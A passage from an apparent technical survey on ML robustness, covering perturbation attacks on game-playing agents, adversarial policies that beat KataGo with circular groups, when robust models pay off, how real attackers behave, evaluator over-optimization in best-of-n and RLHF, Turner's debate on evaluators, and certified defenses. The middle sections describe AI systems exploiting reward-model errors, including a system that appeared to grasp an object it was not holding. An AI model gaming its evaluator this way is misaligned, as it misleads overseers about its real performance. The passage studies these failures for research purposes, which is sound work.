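However, the test has to include the states the agent reaches after a mistake. If a safety driver takes the wheel after every mistake, the log records each initial error but not what would have followed, so the measured rate is closer to the error rate used in the T² bound. Retraining also changes which states the agent visits, so developers have to measure the rate again.

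### Small changes to what an agent sees

Researchers first applied norm-ball perturbations to agents through their observations. In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the screen images given to Atari-playing agents, and found that small pixel changes sharply reduced the agents' scores. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state s, an adversary replaces the true observation with another one, ν(s), from a norm ball around it. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true s.

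A classifier has failed by definition if an attack changes its label, but an agent whose action changes may still do just as well, because many actions hardly affect the result. At a critical moment, though, the change may lose it the whole game. The stability of an agent's actions is therefore only a rough proxy for its total reward, which is what matters.

Zhang and colleagues, and others after them, trained agents whose actions stay nearly constant throughout the ball, but this does not necessarily help with other changes. In 2023, Ezgi Korkmaz reported that ordinary agents withstood natural changes to the screen, such as shifts in brightness and contrast, better than agents trained against worst-case perturbations. Adversarial training had, however, helped against ordinary damage with most of the medical images described earlier.

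Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, altered the world instead of the agent's view of it. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions into a pot, dish out the soup and serve it. One agent controlled both cooks. Before each game, the researchers made up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. Unlike Amidar's altered boards, all these states can come up in normal play, since either cook could have put the objects there. They chose the changes at random or used an attack that estimated which ones would most disturb the agent's usual actions.

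They compared an ordinary agent with three that had protective training. RADIAL, an existing method, trains an agent to withstand small worst-case changes to its observations, here up to 1/255. Another agent trained from varied kitchens. The third used the researchers' own method, which first teaches an agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the usual one, then continues with trial-and-error training in both. Averaged over the six kitchen layouts, the scores were:

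| Agent | Usual kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The ordinary agent lost about seven eighths of its score because of a few objects that nobody had placed there to harm it. The task had not become that much harder, since a better-trained agent scored 249 in randomly altered kitchens. This failure should worry people who judge systems by their reliability as much as people who want local guarantees, because colleagues leave things like onions on the counter in any real kitchen.

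RADIAL gave limited protection here because an onion on a counter changes the agent's input by far more than 1/255, which puts the state outside the ball in which RADIAL encourages stability. The RADIAL agent did better than the ordinary one in altered kitchens but scored a third lower in the usual kitchen. Training from varied kitchens lowered the score in the usual one by almost nothing and produced roughly three times RADIAL's scores in altered ones. As with the random opening actions in Amidar, experience of more states protected the agent best. All these results come from a simple two-dimensional game, and Wang and Liu leave tests on real robots to later work.

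### Go positions that ordinary opponents do not produce

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is the strongest openly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, which can range from none to millions, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so almost all the positions it trained on are ones that two copies of KataGo would reach.

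Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

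Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It won all of 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

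This adversary is a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it wins by leading KataGo into building a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounding the loop over the course of a hundred moves or more. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs judge circular groups badly and that these groups are normally very rare.

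Wang and colleagues found signs of the problem inside the network. They compared its activity on a position with a circular group and on the same position with one stone changed to break the circle. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained on circular positions, differed from the original in much the same channels.

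The trick is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in an official match in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

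Circular positions are legal and reachable, but normal opponents have no reason to aim for them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. An evaluator who sampled games from those years would have found almost nothing wrong. After the attack became public, people used it to beat several other leading Go programs. These programs had already been vulnerable, but their earlier opponents had not known about the weakness.

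### Defenses against old and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its training games (at first 0.08%) from positions where a circular attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits. It used a slightly different circular attack.

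Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense further and added two of their own. They expected Go to be a favorable case because the programs play far better than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and an opponent who tries to win is part of the game, so playing well and resisting attack should not conflict. Go has no natural norm ball, so they defined robustness by three other criteria. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an adversary against it should take a lot of compute, and more search should help it overcome its weaknesses.

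Tseng and colleagues' first new defense was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. For the second defense, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighborhoods of the board, so they might have trouble with a loop that stretches across it, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against every defended program.

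| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Circular group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploited a new weakness in KataGo. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Training this adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

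The defenses made attacks harder but did not stop them. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on the research group FAR.AI's website, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained from an early checkpoint with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Running a lot of search therefore gives real protection against some attacks.

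The arms race also shows why good results against known attacks are little evidence that a program will withstand new ones. Each new KataGo, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier ones. The next adversary often won again by varying the size of the loop or the stones inside it. A person who understands one of these attacks can defend against the others with little extra effort, but KataGo apparently learned the individual variants without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a secure program, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

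Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence that self-play is not the whole explanation. They trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one combining convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players. Each network played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, from 24 openings that already contained a circular pattern. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, despite having been trained on human play. Strong human players rarely build circular groups either, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who plays the training games.

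The mixed network lost only 23.91% of those games and was the stronger player in ordinary games. This is the most encouraging result so far, because the improvement came without any training on circular attacks. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and it would probably lose more often to one. KataGo's own defense looked complete against the original adversary until further training let that adversary win nearly half its games.

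## Who chooses the inputs: chance, an attacker or the system's own search

KataGo's weakness with circular groups rarely showed until an opponent chose moves to expose it. Judging a system by its actual inputs therefore requires saying what selects them.

Inputs can arise by chance, without regard to where the system's errors are, or come from an attacker who looks for those errors. A system can also do the selecting itself, for example by generating many possible answers and keeping the one rated highest by a learned evaluator, a trained model that scores another system's outputs or plans. Nobody intends a failure in that case, but the search may still select answers that the evaluator mistakenly rates too high.

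Suppose the inputs that trigger an error make up one ten-thousandth of the operational distribution. Inputs drawn at random from that distribution will trigger it about once in 10,000 times, while an attacker who knows which inputs trigger it can do so every time. How often the system's own search finds the error depends on how many candidates the search covers.

### How many attacks justify a more stable model

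If chance alone selects the inputs, the model with the lower λ makes fewer mistakes, and stability matters only to the extent that it lowers λ. If attackers also choose inputs, a developer may have to choose between a model that does better on ordinary inputs and one that does better under attack.

Let the ordinary model have accuracy a₀ on ordinary inputs and r₀ on attacked ones, and let the more stable model have accuracies a₁ and r₁. With q again as the share of inputs that attackers supply, the overall accuracies are

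(1 − q)a₀ + q·r₀ and (1 − q)a₁ + q·r₁

Switching to the stable model costs a₀ − a₁ on ordinary inputs and gains r₁ − r₀ on attacked ones. The gain outweighs the cost if q(r₁ − r₀) is greater than (1 − q)(a₀ − a₁), which means

q > (a₀ − a₁) / ((a₀ − a₁) + (r₁ − r₀))

For example, suppose the ordinary model gets 95% of ordinary inputs right and none of the attacked ones, while the stable model gets 87% and 55%. The threshold at which the two are equally accurate overall is 8/(8 + 55), or 12.7% of inputs attacked. If 5% of inputs are attacked, the ordinary model is more accurate, with 90.3% right compared with 85.4%. If 20% are attacked, the stable model is more accurate, with 80.6% right compared with 76%.

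The formula also applies when chance determines the inputs. With damaged slides in place of attacked inputs, it gives the 37% threshold for Mouton and colleagues' tissue-slide networks.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's threshold of 7.1%, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, is the same kind of break-even point, between an undefended network and one trained by adversarial logit pairing. This method encourages a network to give similar scores to the clean and perturbed versions of an image. A third network, trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than the paired network on ordinary images and than the undefended one under attack.

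A compromise can lose in this way if it gives up too much accuracy on ordinary inputs for what it gains on attacked ones. In the example above, a third model might get 90% of ordinary inputs and 20% of attacked ones right. It would overtake the ordinary model only when attacks reach 20% of inputs, but the stable model beats both once attacks reach 12.7%.

The 7.1% figure assumes that attackers limit how much they change any color value and find perturbations with a ten-step search. A stronger search lowers r₁ and raises the threshold. Other researchers broke the logit-pairing defense with a stronger attack later in 2018, so its true threshold was much higher, if it had one at all.

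The threshold also depends on how much harm each error does. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, k multiplies the term r₁ − r₀. With k = 100, the threshold in the example falls from 12.7% to about 0.15%, so a bank might sensibly accept a less accurate model even if attacks are rare.

However, the threshold rises if attackers use methods that the stable model does not resist. If only one attack in ten stays inside the norm ball and the rest work equally well against both models, the stable model's advantage under attack is a tenth as large, and the threshold rises to 59%.

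Finally, q may change once the developer has chosen a model, since attackers may give up or switch to another method.

### How real attackers find errors

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give little priority to defenses against adversarial examples. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by gradient calculations like those in the fast gradient sign method.

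They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize web pages that imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to sort them. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes these pages as evading the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe them only as close to its decision boundary.

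The vast majority of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers examined a few of the others, they found tricks known for decades. Local stability around the training pages would probably have helped little with most of the pages, because they were not near any training page. Better coverage of what phishing pages look like would have helped more.

Large services also make it hard to find a model's mistakes by trial and error. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The early layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and takes time to appear, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped.

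A 2021 contest gives some idea of what skilled attackers do when free to experiment. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries was a poor measure of effort. Researchers mostly ignore that effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of human work.

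None of this proves that real attackers never compute gradients, and the researchers say they cannot prove it yet. An incident report may record that a page got through but not how its creator designed it. A subtle attack that succeeds may go unreported.

Published examples are also a poor guide to how often attacks happen. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organization. Academics had carried out some of these attacks, sometimes against a working product but without malice. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone else would want to carry it out.

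Incident collections have grown since then, but they still can't be used to estimate q. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) classified 6,639 incidents. About 95% came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which mostly describe weaknesses that someone could exploit. The other 342 came from a database of AI-related harms and controversies, such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfake misuse. Neither collection counts the inputs that systems handled without trouble, so neither can show what share of inputs are attacks.

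*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives more specific reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are practical against systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders normally cannot see such a model's gradients or submit queries to it, and the features it measures constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. The paper also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it takes this point from Apruzzese and colleagues rather than from a new survey.

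Attackers without access to a model can often still fool it with attacks computed on another model. They can also search for errors without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one method, in which the attacker makes random changes, keeps the best result and repeats. Gradients make the search more efficient because they show which changes are most promising.

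People who attack language models also tend to use ordinary language and trial and error. They can write any text, so the norm ball around an existing text is not a natural limit on what they do.

The evidence on real attackers favors testing systems against the methods attackers actually use, including crude ones. It offers little support for trading accuracy for stability within a norm ball. But attackers use simple methods because those methods are easy and effective, and they may switch to others if defenses improve or automated search becomes easier.

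### When a system picks its own highest-scoring output

A search can expose errors without any attacker. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n candidate outputs, a learned evaluator scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rates one output in 10,000 as excellent, higher than any other candidate. If the candidates are independent, the probability that at least one is such an error is

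1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Number of candidates | Chance that the system returns a wrongly rated output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The evaluator's error rate on the candidates is one in 10,000 in every row. But the system returns only the top-scoring candidate, and the more candidates there are, the more likely that candidate is to be one the evaluator misjudged. A test on randomly chosen outputs would miss this effect and show the evaluator to be 99.99% accurate.

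For the risk to stay at 1% with 10,000 candidates, the evaluator could overrate only about one output in a million. By the rule of 3/n, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

Only overrating causes this problem. If the evaluator underrates a good output, the system loses one candidate and usually has others, but it selects an output that the evaluator overrates. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to favor options whose value has been overestimated.

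However, the 63% figure depends on the errors outranking everything else. Suppose instead that scores have a maximum, which the evaluator gives both to the 1% of outputs that are excellent and to the one in 10,000 that it overrates. A large search then picks at random among these outputs, and only about 1% of its choices are bad, however many candidates it considers. If only one output in a million is excellent, about 99% of its choices are bad. Search is therefore riskiest on difficult tasks, where excellent outputs are rarer than the evaluator's mistakes.

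Training can turn up errors that random sampling would almost never find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train an evaluator called a reward model to predict their preferences. They then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Each round makes high-scoring outputs more common. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of output, that kind may become the usual response, even if the main model initially produced it only once in a million times.

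*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, reports that reward models for language gave high scores to gibberish even when developers kept updating them during training. Developers therefore penalize the main model for moving too far from its original behavior. Human evaluators can make similar mistakes. In one case FAR.AI mentions, a trained system looked to people as if it were grasping an object when it was not.

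In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this kind of over-optimization develops. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then optimized outputs against the smaller models, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first, then leveled off and fell.

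For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score roughly followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the original. α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce the benefit. The true score is highest at d = α/(2β), and further search lowers it. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. Increasing the number of candidates 625-fold therefore only about doubles d.

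Larger reward models, and more data to train them, reduced the damage. FAR.AI notes that best-of-n sampling performed about as well as reinforcement learning in these experiments and stayed closer to the original model, but that it takes too much compute when n is large. The experiments measured disagreement between two models, so they don't show where the peak would be if people judged the outputs.

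### Which designs put pressure on the evaluator

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about how much evaluator errors matter. FAR.AI distinguishes between a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper's errors if it can find them and has an incentive to do so. FAR.AI rated several designs on this basis but stressed that the ratings were subjective.

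| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people judge the main system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Main system imitates examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then improvement by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
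| Helper only audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system can learn to exploit its evaluator without intending to. When developers train a system to get high scores, exploiting the evaluator is one way to get them, and a simple optimization process can find it. Training a system to imitate people creates much less pressure to do this because it rewards similarity to the examples rather than a high score. The drawback is that the system's performance then stays close to that of the people it imitates.

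An imitation-trained model can still face the same problem if someone asks it only for outputs with extremely high scores. In a discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, commenters considered a game in which random button presses almost never beat the first major opponent. A model could train on a million random games that include no wins. Asking it for a winning game then requires it to go beyond anything it learned, even though wins are technically part of the distribution it was trained to imitate.

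Audits also become a form of search if developers keep submitting versions of a system until one passes. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a dangerous system 1% of the time. If a developer submits 20 dangerous versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. FAR.AI expects such retries because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive system after one failed check.

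### Turner's case against evaluators that are right everywhere

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis warns that an evaluator that is right about almost every natural input isn't safe to guide an enormous search, because the search may end at unnatural inputs where the evaluator behaves very differently. On this view, the evaluator needs to be correct on every input the search could reach, including those that would never occur otherwise.

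The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts this for one kind of design, an agent whose main goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. In essays from 2022, he argued that if such an agent is capable enough and can consider enough plans, it will find one that fools the evaluator. He expected this even for simple goals such as making diamonds or planting flowers, so he did not think the difficulty came from the complexity of human values. He concluded that developers should avoid the design and do not need an evaluator that is right everywhere.

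Turner illustrated the alternative with two imaginary children. One child wants only to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. As he gets smarter, he discovers flaws in her judgment. For example, she is attracted to the gym teacher, so she rates plans slightly higher if they involve time near the gym. Eventually he spends his effort exploiting such flaws. The other child cares about hard work itself. His own judgment may have the same flaws, but he has no reason to look for them, because fooling himself would not get any work done.

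In Turner's account, values influence an agent's decisions, but the agent does not search for inputs that make those influences as strong as possible. Its values can therefore fail in some situations without causing harm. He gives the example of a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this and cares about his wife, he can stay away from the house and try to change. He is then like an agent that lowers its error rate by avoiding the states where it acts badly. The protection fails if something forces the man into the house or the agent into those states.

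On Turner's account, such an agent may still overestimate some options, as a person choosing among three research projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood. But a small error in an ordinary choice is much less dangerous than the largest error an exhaustive search can find. An agent that can predict its own mistakes would also avoid searches likely to mislead it, for the same reason that people avoid situations in which they know they make bad decisions.

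### Replies to Turner

One objection is that the agent has to get its values from somewhere. If developers train it with rewards for collecting diamonds and accidentally reward it for collecting cubic zirconia, an imitation diamond, it may learn to value both. The agent's values would then include the evaluator's errors.

Turner replied that developers would need to give good feedback in the situations the agent experiences in training, at least until it is capable enough to guide its own development. He regards this as a far smaller task than guaranteeing correct scores in every situation that could have arisen.

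His distinction is sound for reinforcement learning that updates a policy only on outputs the policy has produced. An evaluator's mistake about an output that never appears doesn't affect training, so the evaluator doesn't need to score every possible output correctly.

But training changes which outputs the evaluator has to judge. Once the policy happens to produce an overrated output, training makes similar outputs more common, and the evaluator's accuracy can fall from 99.99% to almost nothing even though the evaluator itself has not changed. Developers need it to be reliable on all the outputs that training will produce, and they cannot sample those in advance. FAR.AI's argument therefore still applies to the training stage of Turner's proposal, though less strongly if people notice overrated outputs early and correct the scores.

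Other critics doubted that an agent with values differs much from one that pursues high ratings. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, it may produce many objects that only it counts as diamonds. The programmer will see an exploited error, even though the agent is pursuing what it values. Turner considers this a real danger but a different one, because the agent is not searching for flaws in anyone's judgment.

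In Turner's sketch of the planning process, the agent starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time and accepts one if it predicts more diamonds. This looks like a search for plans with a high score. If each change had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of fooling the agent, then over 200 rounds, or up to 1,000 changes, the chance that at least one would fool it could reach about 9.5%.

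Turner answered that training shapes both the plans an agent generates and how it evaluates them. An agent rewarded for making diamonds would learn to generate plans about making diamonds, so plans that exploit errors in its own predictions should be much rarer than one in 10,000. In the same discussion, he admitted that he had no precise definition of the difference between the two kinds of agent. He supported his answer with thought experiments and a sketch of an algorithm. Experiments on trained systems would be needed to show whether such plans are that rare.

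Another critic accepted Turner's description of immature agents but expected capable ones to outgrow it. For example, habits learned at school no longer help a child in unfamiliar surroundings, so a child who wants to keep working hard has to make hard work an explicit goal and plan for it. A sufficiently reflective agent might do the same with all its values, combining them into a single goal and pursuing it as effectively as possible. Any mistake in that goal would then be exposed to a powerful search. If this is right, Turner's argument holds only until an agent starts to reason this way.

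Turner's argument therefore covers agents that act on learned values and limit their own searches. It does not apply to best-of-n sampling with a large n or to a planner that searches for the highest-rated plan, and he does not claim that it does.

### Whether training can remove the errors

If developers do use an evaluator to guide a strong search, they need to know how far they can improve the evaluator. Davis recounts a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that no matter how much computing power went into ordinary training, neural networks would retain strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano thought adversarial training would most likely work if the network was large enough and had enough data.

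Davis considers later work on images a hopeful sign for Christiano's view. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to withstand small perturbations, then searched for larger ones that still changed the classifiers' answers. They allowed changes of up to 30 in Euclidean distance, while two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. The resulting images also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed them for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. People therefore seem to share some of the classifiers' remaining errors.

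In a comment on the essay, the writer Wei Dai argued that this success would be hard to repeat for an evaluator of plans. Adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do, but a very capable search could consider almost any plan. It also requires correct labels. The label is usually assumed to be constant across a norm ball, but a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a disaster. Asking people to label each case would be slow, and the image experiments suggest that people can be fooled too. Dai thinks adversarial training treats symptoms without fixing the underlying problem.

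Dai's point about labels is the more serious obstacle, because better networks would not remove it. It also limits how much local stability can help. Even an evaluator that is stable in a norm ball around every plan it trained on may be wrong about a plan far from all of them, and nothing keeps a strong search near those training plans.

FAR.AI was not optimistic about removing the errors either. In 2023, its researchers guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society and a 35% chance of never solving it. They would count the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. For example, a flawed reward model might lead a self-driving car to circle the block in response to certain stickers, which would be annoying but far less serious than a crash.

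They therefore suggested designs that can tolerate some errors. Developers could use several kinds of evaluator, so that a bad plan is accepted only if all of them overrate it. If two evaluators each overrate one plan in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will overrate the same plan only once in 100 million. But errors often transfer between models, so the benefit would probably be much smaller unless the evaluators work in very different ways.

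Another suggestion is to return the main system to an earlier version from time to time and train it again with the latest evaluator. If the main system has learned to exploit an error in the evaluator, people can correct the error before retraining. The evaluator doesn't have to resist every exploit the first time, as long as the same one doesn't keep working. Comparing the old and new versions of the main system may also reveal exploits that nobody had noticed, because the two should behave differently wherever the correction mattered.

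## What a local guarantee covers and what it costs

The labeling problem that Wei Dai raised for plans is less serious for images, since a tiny change rarely alters what an image shows. Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier much harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that the classifier will withstand every small change. Developers who want a certificate can use Lipschitz bounds or randomized smoothing instead.

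### Training on the worst point found

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form. Let θ stand for the numbers that training adjusts. The developer looks for the θ that minimizes

E[max loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ no larger than ε, and the average covers all training images x with their labels y. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the training program searches for it:

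1. Take a training image and calculate, for each color value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
3. If the image has left the norm ball, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a fixed number of times, then adjust the network to lower its loss on the resulting image.

The first two steps are the fast gradient sign method with a smaller step size. As Brau and colleagues point out, the search may miss the worst point, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A low loss can mean either that the network is stable or that the search missed the worst point.

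### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A Lipschitz certificate starts from the scores that a classifier gives to each class. Suppose that moving the input by a distance of 1 can move the list of scores by at most L, with both distances Euclidean. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, which gives a top speed of √2 · L. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

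r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

Brau and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks on the same picture. In the ordinary network, the gap between the top two scores was 10.2, but changing the picture by about 0.07 could close it. The other network, with L = 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a gap of only 0.34. A wide gap is therefore evidence of stability only if the developer also knows how fast it can close as the input changes.

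It is hard to find a small enough L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the bound is 1,024, and a gap of 10 certifies a radius of just 0.007. Designers therefore build networks from layers that cannot amplify a change. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a matrix, and an orthogonal matrix preserves every distance, as a rotation does.

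Ordinary training steps would soon make the matrices lose their orthogonality. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prevented this by changing each matrix only in ways that keep it orthogonal, using an approximation that takes little computation and is accurate when the steps are small. They also replaced convolutions, the operations that combine neighboring pixels, with shifts of the image, because they proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a reversal of sign. Their networks had one to two billion adjustable numbers, compared with at most 32 million in most earlier networks of this type, and the results kept improving with size.

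A single run of such a network gives both the label and the radius. But developers also have to train it to produce wide gaps, for example by penalizing it whenever the correct class leads by less than √2 · L · ε. Brau and colleagues describe a training setting that increases certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified) at large radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. They also explain that attention, the central operation in language models, has no finite L in its usual form. They know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

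Certifying an ordinary network after training is harder. For common designs, deciding whether a ball contains a change of label is NP-complete, so exact methods become too slow on large networks. Faster methods solve a simplified version of the problem and may fail to certify a stable input.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. A program makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

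(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof depends on a Lipschitz bound. For any original classifier, moving the input by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. At r = 1.16, each can change by at most 2.33, just enough to bring both to zero and tie the vote at 50% each. The noise-distance formula for a flat boundary also gives 1.16 for these numbers, but the certificate holds for a boundary of any shape. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original classifier, run once without noise, may still be wrong at a point very close to the input.

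More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also makes the copies harder to classify. In this example, doubling σ to 1 would increase the radius only if the winning class still got more than about 88% of the votes.

The method is also slow, because the program has to estimate pA by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, then by the rule of 3/n, pA is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.37 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius is 2.01. It grows by less than 50% for a hundred times as much computing, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

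### One input, one distance and one radius

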